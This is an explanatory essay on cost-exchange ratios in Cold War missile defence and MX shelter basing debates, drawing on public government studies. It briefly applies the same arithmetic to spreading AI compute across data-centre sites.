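# Cost-exchange ratios between adding AI compute sites and striking them

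## What is a cost-exchange ratio?

A cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends to add a target, or to protect its targets, with what its opponent must spend to overcome the addition. American defence planners began using the ratio in the 1960s to judge whether defences against nuclear missiles were worth building. They later applied it to schemes for spreading out and hiding the missiles themselves. The ratio can be used for anything valuable that an owner can divide among many places, including the data centres where companies develop artificial intelligence (AI). Some strategists now discuss these data centres as possible targets in a conflict between states.

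Suppose a defender can add a target for $100 million, and an attacker must spend $150 million to be confident of destroying it. If each has $3 billion, the defender can add thirty targets but the attacker can afford to attack only twenty, so ten survive. If the attacker instead needs only $50 million per target, it can attack all thirty for $1.5 billion, half its budget.

Planners call each separate place that an attacker must hit, because a weapon aimed elsewhere would not destroy it, an aim point. The ratio is then:

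cost-exchange ratio = attacker's cost of covering one more aim point ÷ defender's cost of adding it

The ratio is 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A ratio above 1 favours the defender, and one below 1 favours the attacker. The ratio alone determines who runs out of money first only if the two budgets are equal. An attacker can keep up as long as its budget divided by the defender's is at least the ratio. With $4.5 billion, it could therefore afford to strike all thirty targets in the first case as well.

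Both costs in the formula are marginal costs, meaning the cost of one more unit, excluding what has already been spent. Suppose a defender has spent $2 billion on a design, a factory and the first ten targets, and an eleventh would cost $100 million. When deciding whether to build the eleventh, the defender should ignore the $2 billion because it is already spent. Including it would raise the average cost to about $191 million per target. With the attacker's cost at $150 million, the ratio would then drop from 1.5 to 0.8 and appear to favour the attacker. A defender who has built nothing yet does have to count the upfront spending, so planners also look at the threshold cost, which is what a defender must spend before any useful part of the force survives an attack.

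### The 1964 studies and the case against missile defence

An intercontinental ballistic missile carries one or more nuclear warheads from one continent to another. The United States and the Soviet Union kept many of theirs in silos, which are hardened underground launchers, to protect them from a first strike. In *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, defined a first-strike capability as the ability to eliminate the other side's forces for striking back. He counted 1,000 American underground launchers for the Minuteman missile.

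Three years earlier a team under Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer, had worked out what it would cost the United States to hold down the damage from a Soviet attack. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964) covered shelters, interceptor missiles, defences against bombers, and American missiles fired at Soviet ones before launch. The analysts fixed the share of American industry that was to survive, added one more Soviet missile to the attack, and calculated how much extra spending would bring the share back to where it had been. With defences around the cities alone, offsetting one missile cost $80 million if half of industry was to survive and $500 million if 80% was. A reliable Soviet missile cost about $25 million. With the attacker's cost on top, the ratio runs from 0.31 down to 0.05, dismal for the defender. (The analysts put the defender's cost on top, so in their tables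 a high number is the bad one.)

The United States fared better once its missiles could destroy some Soviet missiles in their silos. At a Soviet outlay of $15 billion, with 70% of industry surviving, each further Soviet dollar cost the United States only about 90 cents to offset. Yet total American spending was roughly $49 billion, 3.3 times the Soviet total. The total was so much higher because 250 Soviet missiles were on submarines or in unknown places, where the United States could not target them, and only city defences could stop them. The 3.3 ratio was the relevant figure for deciding whether to enter this race, and the 90 cents for someone already in it.

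Kent's approach soon became official, with studies by each of the armed services. The U.S. Department of Defense's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (September 1964) drew these together and judged every defence by its marginal cost, meaning what it cost to negate one more thousand pounds of missile payload. In one of its examples, the attacker has the advantage. A Soviet interceptor system would have cost about $2 million for each incoming object it shot down. American missiles could carry five warheads for every thousand pounds of payload, so stopping a thousand pounds would have cost the Soviets $10 million. Adding a thousand pounds on new submarine missiles would have cost the Americans about $7 million, which gives a ratio of attacker's cost to defender's cost of 0.7.

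Much of this depended on how the analysts counted costs. They treated most spending up to 1965 as sunk. On that basis, if each country spent one and a half times as much on limiting damage as the other spent on causing it, 84% of Americans and 57% of Soviet citizens would survive. When the analysts priced American forces as if all of them still had to be bought, and left out the American advantage in hunting submarines, the figures became 78% and 67%. They also warned that they had priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had built them, so the ratios did not measure the strain on either economy.

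McNamara turned this into an argument against defending American cities. In late 1966 McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, opposed using Nike-X, the Army's planned system of radars and interceptors, against a heavy Soviet attack. His ratio was a range, because it depended on how many American deaths the Soviets thought they must be able to threaten. If 22 million was enough to deter, they could cancel $4 of American defence with $1 of new mobile missiles. At 44 million the two sides paid the same. At 66 million the Soviets had to spend $1.67 for each American dollar, a ratio that favours the defence. (McNamara also thought the estimates for Nike-X were probably 50 to 100% too low, and a doubling would bring even that 1.67 down to 0.83.)

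McNamara's argument did not depend on the ratio being below 1, though. A heavy defence costing $19.4 billion would cut American deaths in a Soviet first strike from 100 million to 10 million if Moscow did not respond to the defence, but only to 75 million if it responded with 650 mobile missiles. McNamara was virtually certain that it would respond, whatever the price. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he made the same case publicly, claiming that money was not the issue because a heavy American defence would push the Soviets to build enough missiles to cancel it. A cost-exchange ratio measures how expensive a race would be for each side, but not whether the other side will race anyway. McNamara's conclusion rested mostly on his judgement that the Soviets would.

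### Nitze's test

Missile defence returned in the 1980s with President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for stopping missiles in flight, partly from space. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, gave a speech about moving the United States from relying on offence to relying on defence. He gave it in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Nitze set two conditions for the move. The defence had to be survivable, because otherwise, as Time magazine reported him saying, it would be a tempting target. It also had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding to the defence had to cost less than adding the missiles to beat it. By 1989, when he was still pressing both points, they had become known as the Nitze Criteria, according to *No Retirement, 1989–2004*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold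 Warrior*.

The second condition applies the cost-exchange ratio with a pass mark of 1. It was appealing because it addressed McNamara's objection on its own terms. If each new interceptor costs less than the missile needed to offset it, the other side has a reason to stop building, but as the 1966 figures showed, that does not guarantee it will stop.

Supporters of the programme thought it would pass. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) conceded that the ratio had possibly been unfavourable in the late 1960s but argued that electronics had since changed it. A $3,000 personal computer could do roughly what a $5 million mainframe had done twenty years earlier, and defences needed computing far more than missiles did, because missile guidance was already nearly as good as it could get. This is a reasonable argument that the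 ratio was moving in the defence's favour, but the paper gave no figure for the cost of an interception relative to the price of a new Soviet missile. It also admitted that the ratio probably could not yet be estimated for ground-based lasers attacking the defence's satellites.

### From interceptors to aim points

Interceptors and additional aim points both raise an attacker's costs. An interceptor stops some of the attacker's weapons, and each new aim point requires another weapon to hit it. A planner can therefore ask whether either addition costs less than the attacker's response to it. American planners seriously made this comparison when they considered building thousands of shelters for the MX missile, but the idea existed by January 1964.

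Kent's team first assumed that the Soviets would put three missiles at each aim point, then repeated the calculation with one. The table, from the U.S. Department of Defense's January study, shows the American dollars needed to offset Soviet dollars when the Soviets spend $15 billion.

| US industry surviving | Three missiles per aim point: next dollar | Three missiles per aim point: total | One missile per aim point: next dollar | One missile per aim point: total |
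|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

The United States was defending its cities, but it did so partly by attacking Soviet silos. In the contest over silos it was therefore the attacker, and the Soviets, who owned the aim points, were the defenders. The American cost is already the numerator, so the rise from 0.9 to 3 in the bottom row is a large gain for the side that spread its missiles out. The ratio doesn't reflect only the cost of covering a silo, since part of the American money went on city defences. But the two calculations differed only in how many missiles shared an aim point.

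The September study extended this idea to the size of each missile. By the analysts' cost formula, a missile with five times the payload cost only about twice as much. With $12 billion the Soviets could buy roughly 310 very large missiles carrying a total of 9.2 million pounds, or roughly 590 smaller ones carrying 3.5 million. The analysts then modeled an attack by 1,000 reliable American warheads, each with a 60% chance of destroying its target. About 400,000 pounds of usable payload survived in the force of large missiles and 700,000 in the force of smaller ones, though the large missiles were the better buy against a small attack. The U.S. Department of Defense used the term "balanced proliferation" for giving up economies of scale, and in this case more than half of the payload, to have more left after an attack.

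### AI sites and the damage ratio

An AI cluster is a large set of specialised chips wired together to work on one computation. The biggest computations are training runs, in which the chips adjust a model's internal numbers using huge amounts of data, often for weeks or months. Operators measure a data-centre campus in megawatts, the electrical power it can draw, because power limits how many chips it can run. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 100-megawatt campus can run 50,000 chips. In the cost-exchange ratio, a site is a campus that an attacker must target separately.

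"Adding a site" can mean splitting the same number of chips across more sites, or buying more chips and building a new site to hold them. Splitting adds only the overhead of an extra site, such as more land, staff and network links. Buying more chips adds those costs plus the buildings and the chips, which make up most of the total.

The cost-exchange ratio is easy to confuse with the damage ratio, which is the value destroyed at a site divided by the cost of the strike that destroys it. A high damage ratio is good for the attacker. Kent's team used a similar measure when they assumed that Soviet missiles would go to targets in order of the industrial value each missile destroyed.

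Suppose a company has $5 billion of chips and buildings. Dividing them among five sites instead of four adds $50 million to the cost, and each site is then worth about $1 billion. Disabling one site costs an attacker $100 million. The cost-exchange ratio is 2, so the company can keep adding sites for half of what an attacker must spend to disable them. The damage ratio is 10, because each successful strike destroys ten dollars of assets for every dollar spent. Although the cost-exchange ratio favors the company, an attacker with $500 million could still disable all five sites.

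If the company instead buys $1 billion of new chips and buildings for its extra site, the damage ratio is still 10 but the cost-exchange ratio falls to 0.1. The two ratios no longer disagree, and they never will in this case, because the cost of adding the site equals the value lost with it, which makes each ratio the reciprocal of the other. Whether 0.1 is a fair figure depends on why the company bought the chips. If it wanted them anyway for computing, the denominator should include only the extra cost of putting them at a separate site, and the ratio goes back to 2.

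## What did it cost to add a missile shelter, and to cover it?

In the 1964 studies, every extra aim point held a missile. By the late 1970s the US Air Force had a cheaper idea, which it called multiple protective shelters. It would build thousands of concrete shelters, hide a few hundred missiles among them, and move the missiles occasionally so that outsiders could not tell which shelters held them. The defender could then add an aim point without buying another missile, because an attacker would have to aim at every shelter.

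The missile was the MX, a large new intercontinental missile designed to carry ten warheads. American officials wanted to keep it out of silos because Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to hit them. They expected that by the early to mid-1980s the Soviets would be able to destroy more than 90% of the American land-based missile force with about 2,000 warheads, roughly a third of those on Soviet land-based missiles.

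The Senate Budget Committee asked the Congressional Budget Office, which prices proposals for Congress, what the shelters would cost over the long run. Soule and Davison (1979), in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, answered by running the Air Force's cost model with their own assumptions about the Soviet force. (Glenn Kent, by then a retired general, commented on a draft.)

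### The attack in the 1979 model

Soule and Davison first estimated how many warheads the Soviets could fire. Most of the newer Soviet missiles carried multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are several warheads on one missile, each sent to its own target. SALT II, an arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union were then concluding, would allow each side 820 land-based missiles of this kind. Soule and Davison assumed 308 missiles with ten warheads, 400 with six and 112 with four, for a total of 5,928 warheads. In this base case, the Soviets made no special effort to respond to the shelters.

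The Soviets would need some of those warheads to attack missile silos. The United States would retire one Minuteman for each new MX, which would leave 690 Minuteman and 54 older Titan missiles in silos. The Soviets would send two warheads at each silo in case one failed, using 1,488 and leaving 4,440 for the shelters. If 85% of these (3,774) worked and reached their targets, and 98% of those destroyed the shelter they were aimed at, the Soviets would destroy about 3,700 shelters.

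The analysts assumed that the United States wanted 1,000 warheads to survive, enough to destroy most industrial targets in the Soviet Union. The cheapest way to do this was to build 5,500 shelters and 310 MX missiles. About a third of the shelters, 1,800, would still stand after the attack. Because the Soviets didn't know which shelters held missiles, about a third of the missiles would survive too, leaving 100 missiles with 1,000 warheads. That is an average, but the analysts put the chance of fewer than 80 missiles surviving at only 10%. They also assumed, in the attacker's favor, that the explosions would not disable other Soviet warheads arriving nearby.

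The system would cost $34.7 billion in 1980 dollars: $7.1 billion for development, $22.2 billion for construction and missiles, and $5.4 billion for twelve and a half years of operation. The total excludes the nuclear warheads, whose price was secret.

### The threshold cost

Soule and Davison then varied the number of warheads that had to survive. The last column here is arithmetic from their totals.

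| Surviving warheads | Shelters | MX missiles | Total cost | Cost per additional surviving warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4,700 | 190 | $30.9 billion | $62 million (average of the first 500) |
| 1,000 | 5,500 | 310 | $34.7 billion | $7.6 million |
| 1,500 | 6,100 | 420 | $37.8 billion | $6.2 million |
| 2,000 | 6,700 | 520 | $40.7 billion | $5.8 million |

The first 500 warheads saved cost about eight times as much apiece as the next 500, because shelters do little until they outnumber the attacking warheads. On the analysts' percentages, a shelter facing one warhead has about one chance in six of surviving, because the warhead may fail. If the attacker has enough warheads to send a second to each shelter, the chance drops to about one in twenty-four. So 2,500 shelters, nearly half the full system, would save only about 150 of the defender's warheads. Once the shelters outnumber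 the attacking warheads, the attacker must leave some alone, and each shelter added after that means one more goes unattacked.

This is the threshold cost in its plainest form. Congress couldn't buy half the system and expect half the protection, which is why Soule and Davison called it "indivisible". Protection also depended much more on when the last shelter was finished than on when the first was. Construction would start in 1984 and finish in 1990 or 1991, so few missiles would be safe before the late 1980s, although the Pentagon expected the threat to the silos to be substantial by the early 1980s.

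In 1981 the Reagan administration considered the kind of partial deployment that the threshold rules out, with 100 MX missiles in 1,000 shelters. President Jimmy Carter had settled in 1979 on 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters. Medalia (1981), in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, a Congressional Research Service paper, calculated how many missiles in the smaller system would survive an attack. The Air Force assumed that the Soviets would have at most about 2,700 accurate warheads to use against the shelters, each with an 85% chance of destroying its target. The Soviets could therefore send two warheads at every shelter, and 2.25% of the shelters would survive. The system would cost $28.7 billion in 1982 dollars and preserve two of its 100 missiles, which is more than $14 billion per surviving missile.

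Carter's version would have cost $40.7 billion on the same basis. Against the same 2,700 warheads about half its shelters would survive, and so would about 100 missiles. The extra $12 billion, in other words, would have bought almost all the protection. (That sum is arithmetic from Medalia's figures.)

### The price of an added shelter and an added warhead

An additional shelter cost $2.6 million if the builders kept the shelters 7,000 feet apart, so that one large warhead could not destroy two. Against smaller warheads, they could space the shelters 4,000 feet apart, which would lower the cost to $1.8 million per added shelter.

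If the Soviets added warheads, the United States would have to add shelters and some missiles to keep 1,000 of its own warheads safe. Soule and Davison estimated the cost of the American response to several Soviet moves. The last column is again arithmetic, the rise in American cost over the base case divided by the number of warheads the Soviets added.

| Soviet force | Soviet warheads | US shelters | MX missiles | US cost | US cost per added Soviet warhead |
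|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, 820 missiles | 5,928 | 5,500 | 310 | $34.7 billion | – |
| 820 missiles, with a new ten-warhead type | 8,200 | 7,700 | 360 | $41.2 billion | $2.9 million |
| 820 missiles, refitted with smaller warheads | 15,000 | 13,800 | 420 | $47.8 billion | $1.4 million |
| 1,400 missiles, same warheads | 9,100 | 8,900 | 380 | $44.6 billion | $3.1 million |
| 1,400 missiles, refitted with smaller warheads | 23,000 | 21,000 | 520 | $62.5 billion | $1.6 million |

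These agree with Soule and Davison's own rounded figures of about $3 million for each large warhead and $1.4 million to $1.8 million for each small one. The large-warhead costs are easy to reproduce. Against 8,200 warheads, the United States needs 2,200 more shelters at $2.6 million each and 50 more missiles at about $17 million each, which comes to within $100 million of the published increase.

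The same method doesn't work for the small warheads. Adding 8,300 shelters at $1.8 million each and 110 missiles would cost about $16.8 billion, but the published increase is $13.1 billion. The most likely explanation is that the analysts priced all 13,800 shelters at the closer spacing, including the 5,500 in the base case. That would be reasonable for a country that had not built any shelters yet, but a country that already had 5,500 at the wider spacing would pay about $1.9 million for each added warhead.

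### What the Soviets would have paid

The cost-exchange ratio also depends on the attacker's cost per warhead. For large warheads, James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense, had estimated in 1974 what the newest Soviet missiles would cost to deploy. Soule and Davison converted his figures to 1980 dollars, which gave about $47 billion for a thousand six-warhead missiles and $19 billion to $24 billion for slightly more than 300 ten-warhead missiles. That is roughly $6 million to $8 million a warhead, including its share of the cost of a new missile.

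Dividing this by the American cost of about $3 million gives a cost-exchange ratio between 2 and 2.7. The ratio is rough because it depends on five-year-old American estimates of Soviet prices, but those estimates would have to be about double the true prices for the advantage to disappear.

Another reason for doubt is that the Soviets already had three production lines turning out about 125 of these missiles a year to replace older ones with single warheads. If they meant to build the missiles anyway, much of the $8 million was not a cost of covering shelters. The same reasoning applied to the company in the earlier example that wanted its new chips for computing anyway, except that here it lowers the attacker's cost. Soule and Davison made the related point that the Soviets might not find it prohibitive to continue at current rates.

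The Soviets could also add warheads more cheaply by dividing each missile's payload into more, smaller warheads, which planners called fractionation. Their largest missile, the SS-18, had flown with up to ten warheads of at least 600 kilotons each (a kiloton is the explosive power of 1,000 tons of TNT). It could in theory lift about 25 warheads of 200 kilotons. Missiles of the two smaller types could perhaps lift 14 each. Fractionation would take the same 820 missiles from 5,928 warheads to about 15,000. The Soviets would have to design, test and produce the new warheads, but they already owned the rockets and the silos.

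They would also lose little by using smaller warheads. If the missiles were as accurate as American analysts expected them to be by the 1990s, a 200-kiloton warhead would still have a better than 90% chance of destroying a shelter. The shelters were weaker than silos because the plan was to build a great many of them.

Soule and Davison gave no Soviet price for this option and said only that it would be cheaper than adding warheads on new missiles, so the American figures can only be used as break-even prices. The ratio would drop below 1 if the Soviets could refit their 820 missiles for less than about $1.4 million per added warhead, or $13 billion in all. Against a country that had already built its first 5,500 shelters, the break-even price would be closer to $1.9 million per added warhead.

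The largest Soviet build-up, to 23,000 warheads, looks like a worse bargain for Moscow than the refit by itself. It needed 580 more missiles, which would cost around $27 billion at Schlesinger's price of about $47 million for a six-warhead missile. That is almost exactly what the United States would have to spend in reply, and the Soviets would still have to pay for the refit. So the danger to the shelters came from putting more warheads on missiles the Soviets already owned.

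The Air Force, which wanted the shelters, told the analysts it believed the Soviets would pay more than the United States with or without a limit on warheads per missile. Soule and Davison concluded more cautiously that Soviet costs "would appear to be similar to or greater than" American ones. Their numbers support this for large warheads, but they published nothing that could settle the question for small ones.

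They were also cautious about whether a favourable ratio would deter Soviet spending. The Soviets had probably spent more on air defences than the Americans had spent on getting bombers through them, and had kept spending. McNamara had made the same argument about missile defence in the 1960s. But because the accurate MX would threaten Soviet silos, Air Force officials expected Moscow to spend its money on protecting its own missiles instead.

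### Why treaty limits decided the ratio

Under the proposed SALT II treaty, neither side could test an existing missile with more warheads than it had carried before, and the one new type allowed to each side could carry no more than ten. Soule and Davison reasoned that the Soviets would not trust a missile they had not fully tested, so a limit on tests would also limit the warheads they could deploy. Under that limit, the Soviets could reach at most 8,200 warheads on 820 missiles. Each extra warhead would have to come with a new missile, and the Americans could offset it for less than half of what it cost the Soviets. Without the limit, the Soviets could put more warheads on each missile (fractionation), and the ratio of Soviet to American cost might fall below 1 even though the shelters were the same.

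Deeper cuts would have helped more. In March 1977 the Carter administration proposed a ceiling of 550 MIRVed land-based missiles. If the Soviets had accepted that and a ban on testing missiles with more warheads, they would have had about 3,900 warheads, and the shelter system would have cost $26.6 billion. By the same arithmetic as before, each Soviet warhead removed would have saved the United States about $4 million, so an American planner could regard a treaty as cheaper than building more shelters.

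SALT II, however, would expire at the end of 1985, and the last shelters would not be ready until 1990 or 1991, so the ratio depended on limits in a treaty that nobody had negotiated yet. According to Medalia, critics of the plan also objected that once the United States had committed itself to the shelters, its negotiators would have to get limits on Soviet warheads, and Moscow could demand concessions elsewhere in return, which none of the budget figures include.

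Limits on launchers also did not cover missiles in storage. Both countries built spares, and according to one 1979 press report, the Soviet stockpile held 1,000 missiles, some of them older types with a single warhead. If the Soviets could launch these from improvised sites, 5,500 shelters might be far too few. Soule and Davison calculated that another 5,500 shelters would keep 1,000 American warheads safe against 4,500 hidden Soviet ones. The additional shelters would cost $14 billion, or $10 billion at the closer spacing.

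A simple ratio misses that the United States would have to pay for the extra shelters whether or not the hidden warheads existed, so the Soviets could force the expense just by keeping their stockpile secret. Critics told Congress that the shelters gave Moscow a reason to keep it secret. Soule and Davison gave some reasons for doubting the threat: the Soviets would need to practise launching from improvised sites, and if the United States noticed, it could put more bombers and submarines on alert and speed up its own programmes. They still treated uncertainty about the size of the Soviet force as possibly more dangerous than an open build-up.

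Arms control also raised the price of the shelters. The United States wanted the Soviets to be able to count its missiles, so that it could demand the same if they built shelters too. Vertical shelters were the cheapest, at about $30 billion for 200 missiles and 4,500 shelters, but satellites might not be able to see to the bottom of them. Carter chose horizontal shelters, which would cost about $2 billion more for a comparable system.

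The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, found in *MX Missile Basing* (1981) that Carter's 4,600 shelters would be too few if the Soviets kept adding warheads at their recent pace. The United States would then need about 8,250 shelters and 350 missiles by 1990. Medalia cited the same agency's projection for 1995, which assumed no SALT II limits. The Soviets could by then have 12,000 warheads to use on the shelters alone, up from 7,000 in 1990, and the United States would need 12,500 shelters and 550 missiles.

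The shelters would take so long to build that the government would have to choose how many it wanted before it knew how many warheads the Soviets were building. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that keeping 100 MX missiles on alert at sea in small submarines would cost roughly as much as Carter's system, and less than a shelter system big enough for the larger Soviet threat. The Soviets could not cover the submarines by adding warheads, since they would not know where to aim. However, the agency doubted that any of the submarines could be ready before 1990.

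### What an attack would use up

Supporters of the shelters had an argument that didn't depend on Soviet prices. Even if the Soviets could destroy every shelter, they might have to fire most of their missiles to do it. According to Medalia, with American missiles in silos, the Soviets could attack a force carrying 2,152 warheads with 1,052 of their own, one for each silo. That was about a quarter of the Soviet warheads suited to the job. With Carter's shelters, they would need at least 23 warheads to be sure of destroying one MX missile, which carried ten. They would need 5,452 to attack all the shelters and the remaining silos, which would hold 3,552 American warheads. At the start of 1981 the Soviets had only about 4,200 suitable warheads.

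The United States had far more weapons on bombers and submarines than the Soviets did, so supporters argued that such an attack would largely disarm the attacker. Soule and Davison agreed that the shelters might be worth having for this reason even if none of the missiles in them survived. A Soviet warhead used on an empty shelter could not be used on a bomber base or a city.

The argument is good as long as warheads are scarce, but it weakens if fractionation makes them plentiful. A Soviet Union with 15,000 warheads could send 5,452 at the shelters and silos and still have more than 9,500 left, more than twice what it had in 1981. So this argument for the shelters depended on the same treaty limits as the cost-exchange ratio did.

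Critics accepted that an attack would be expensive but argued that the plan suited Soviet forces. Three-quarters of the Soviet Union's deliverable strategic weapons were on land-based missiles, which are good at hitting fixed targets, and the plan would create thousands of fixed targets. Critics also doubted that the United States would do well if the Soviets built shelters of their own, since the Soviets had more empty land and would face fewer objections to using it.

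### Full shelters and empty ones

All these figures assume that the Soviets could not tell which shelters held missiles. If they could, they would not have to hit the empty shelters, and covering them would cost nothing. By Soule and Davison's percentages, 620 warheads aimed in pairs at the 310 full shelters would leave about 13 missiles. A $34.7 billion system would then save roughly 130 American warheads, and the Soviets would still have thousands left.

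The Air Force called this problem "preservation of location uncertainty" and planned to solve it by making each empty shelter look like a full one. Carter's design put a dummy of matching weight in every shelter without a missile, and whenever a transporter visited one shelter in a group it would stop at all 23, so that its route would not reveal where the missile was. Soule and Davison included more than $900 million for such measures, under 3% of the total cost. Nobody knew whether the measures would work for decades against sensors that did not exist yet. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that concealing the missiles amounted to a new technology and expected doubts to remain even after successful tests.

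Soule and Davison also warned that if the Soviets learned to find the missiles, the United States could have little or no warning of this before a war. Supporters replied that Soviet leaders could not be sure they had found every missile, and would be risking their country if they were wrong. This is a fair argument about whether the Soviets would attack, but it is less help to a planner deciding how many shelters to build, because the ratio is not useful if a single discovery can cut it from above 2 to nearly zero.

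Opposition was also growing for other reasons. Most of the shelters were to be built in the valleys of Nevada and Utah, where the Office of Technology Assessment thought construction might make thousands of square miles of rangeland unproductive. In May 1981 the Mormon Church, to which more than 70% of Utah's people belonged, asked the government to find another solution. Reagan had criticised the plan in his campaign, apparently for its cost, complexity and effects on the region.

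Medalia finished his paper on 28 September 1981, while the decision was still pending, and the administration dropped the shelters that autumn. Kintner (1983), in the MIT study *Exoatmospheric Ballistic Missile Defense*, attributed the decision to "technical and political reasons". By the time he wrote, the administration had found no better place to base the MX and, with congressional support, was preparing to put the missiles in the Minuteman silos that had once seemed too vulnerable.

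## Why put one warhead on each missile?

The shelters would have protected the MX by giving an attacker thousands of places to hit. An owner can also protect a force by keeping less in each place, so that each hit destroys less. The MX was poorly designed for this, because it put ten warheads in each silo.

Suppose an attacker sends two warheads at each silo in case one fails. A missile with ten warheads can then attack five silos. The attacker uses 10 warheads to destroy 50 if each silo holds ten, but only 5 if each silo holds one.

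The result is similar when warheads sometimes fail. If each has an 80% chance of destroying its silo, both warheads in a pair fail only 4% of the time, so ten warheads destroy 4.8 silos on average. That is 48 warheads in one case and 4.8 in the other. In general:

attack price = n ÷ (m × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ))

Here n is the number of warheads the attacker sends at each silo, m is the number of warheads in the silo, and p is the chance that one attacking warhead destroys it. In *The ICBM Basing Question* (1991), the physicist Art Hobson called this the "price to attack", meaning the number of warheads an attacker uses for each warhead it destroys. He suggested that a price below 1 is destabilising, because the attacker destroys more warheads than it uses. The price to attack is the inverse of the damage ratio, with both sides counted in warheads instead of dollars.

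| Warheads in each silo | Attack price, one warhead per silo | Attack price, two warheads per silo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.2 |

This table assumes an 80% chance of success. Only the single-warhead missile forces the attacker to use more than one warhead for each one it destroys, however it chooses to fire. Even if half of the attacking warheads fail, an attacker that sends one at each silo holding a ten-warhead missile destroys, on average, five warheads for every one it uses.

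The advantage matters most in a crisis, when each side fears that the other will fire first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, in 100 silos of ten. Whoever fires first needs only 200 warheads to aim two at every silo, and would have 800 left against the other side's 40. If both countries instead keep one warhead in each of 1,000 silos, the first to fire can aim two at only half of them. It would have no warheads left, and its opponent would have 520.

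### The Scowcroft Commission

In November 1982 Reagan proposed putting MX missiles in closely spaced silos, so that the first explosions would destroy the warheads arriving behind them. Critics ridiculed the plan as the "dunce pack" (Miller, 1983, *Leaning on Scowcroft*), and on 7 December the House of Representatives voted 245 to 176 against any money to produce the missile. Reagan then asked a panel under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general and former national security adviser, to find a solution.

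The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), usually called the Scowcroft Commission, recommended "reducing the value and importance of individual strategic targets". It mainly argued that if each missile carries only one warhead, an attacking warhead can destroy at most one. The commission also explained why the United States had instead put several warheads on each missile. Large missiles are cheaper per warhead, partly because they need fewer guidance systems. Arms treaties had also limited launchers, which satellites can easily count, and this encouraged both sides to load more warheads onto each one.

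The commission applied the same reasoning at sea, where a few large submarines would each carry about 200 warheads, and it wanted research to begin on smaller submarines. On land it proposed a single-warhead missile, which became the Midgetman, to enter service in the early 1990s. The missile would weigh about fifteen tons, compared with nearly 100 for the MX. A small missile could sit in a silo or move on a vehicle, so Soviet planners would have several different problems to solve.

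Until it was ready, the United States would put 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos. The commission argued that the country needed a quick answer to the Soviet ability to destroy hardened targets, and that cancelling the MX would remove Moscow's incentive to negotiate. It thought the shelters would protect the missiles reasonably well but shared the earlier doubts about what the shelters would cost if the treaty limits lapsed.

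The obvious criticism of the compromise is that it put the most valuable missiles in the most vulnerable places. Each MX would replace a Minuteman III, which carried three warheads. If each attacking warhead had an 80% chance of success, the number an attacker would use for each warhead destroyed in those 100 silos would fall from 0.7 to 0.2. Miller wrote that, on Reagan's own estimate of how vulnerable silos were, the country would be "putting a high-value target where it can easily be hit".

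The commission's answer was that the Soviets would have trouble timing an attack to destroy both the bombers and the MX missiles in their silos. Soviet land-based missiles took about half an hour to arrive, and missiles from nearby submarines took much less, but only the land-based ones were accurate enough to destroy silos. If the Soviets launched both at once, the bomber bases would be hit more than a quarter of an hour before the silos, and the United States could fire the MX in between. If they delayed the submarine attack so that everything arrived together, the bombers would have time to take off.

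This was a reasonable defence of silos in 1983, but it depended on submarine missiles staying inaccurate, and the commission itself expected them to threaten hardened targets in the 1990s. Hobson pointed out that one quick attack might then hit the silos and the bombers together.

Miller also doubted that the United States would ever get the small missile, its half of the bargain that was to follow the MX. The MX would come at once, while the small missile was ten years away, had few supporters in the Pentagon and depended on arms reductions, without which Soviet multiple-warhead missiles would easily offset it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1983) also doubted that an American move to single warheads would persuade the Soviets to give up their large missiles. The MX plan was itself cut by 1986, from 200 missiles in survivable bases to 50 in "existing, vulnerable silos", according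 to *Modernizing Strategic Nuclear Forces* (Zwart, 1986).

### What 500 single-warhead missiles cost

The commission's package would cost $19.9 billion in 1982 dollars over the five years from 1984, $3 billion less than the closely spaced silos. The MX accounted for $14.6 billion of that. The remaining $5.3 billion, for the small missile, covered only development and research on basing, because the United States would buy most of the small missiles after 1988.

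The later estimates were much higher. *Status of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Program* (GAO, 1985), from Congress's audit office, put Midgetman's life-cycle cost at $43 billion to $49 billion, depending on how survivable the basing was. *Forgoing SALT* (Dombey, 1986), a Congressional Budget Office paper, estimated about $45 billion for 500 missiles, or $90 million a warhead.

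At about the same time, a Pentagon official said that 50 more MX missiles, carrying 500 warheads, would cost about $2 billion (*Midgetman 25 Times Costlier but Is Necessary, Pentagon Says*, Los Angeles Times, 1986). The headline's multiple of 25 probably compares Midgetman's whole life-cycle cost with the purchase price of the extra MXs, which would exaggerate the gap.

*The ICBM Problem Rolls On* (Dudney, 1989) reports a fairer comparison, which General Larry Welch, the Air Force chief of staff, gave the Senate in June 1989. By then the administration wanted to move the 50 existing MX missiles from their silos to trains, which would wait at air bases and spread out over the national rail network in a crisis. The last two rows here are calculated, assuming twenty years of operation.

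| | 500 Midgetmen | 50 MX on trains |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 500 | 500 |
| Programme cost (1989 dollars) | $28.3 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Yearly operation and support | $500 million | $200 million |
| Total over twenty years | $38.3 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Total per warhead | $77 million | $19 million |

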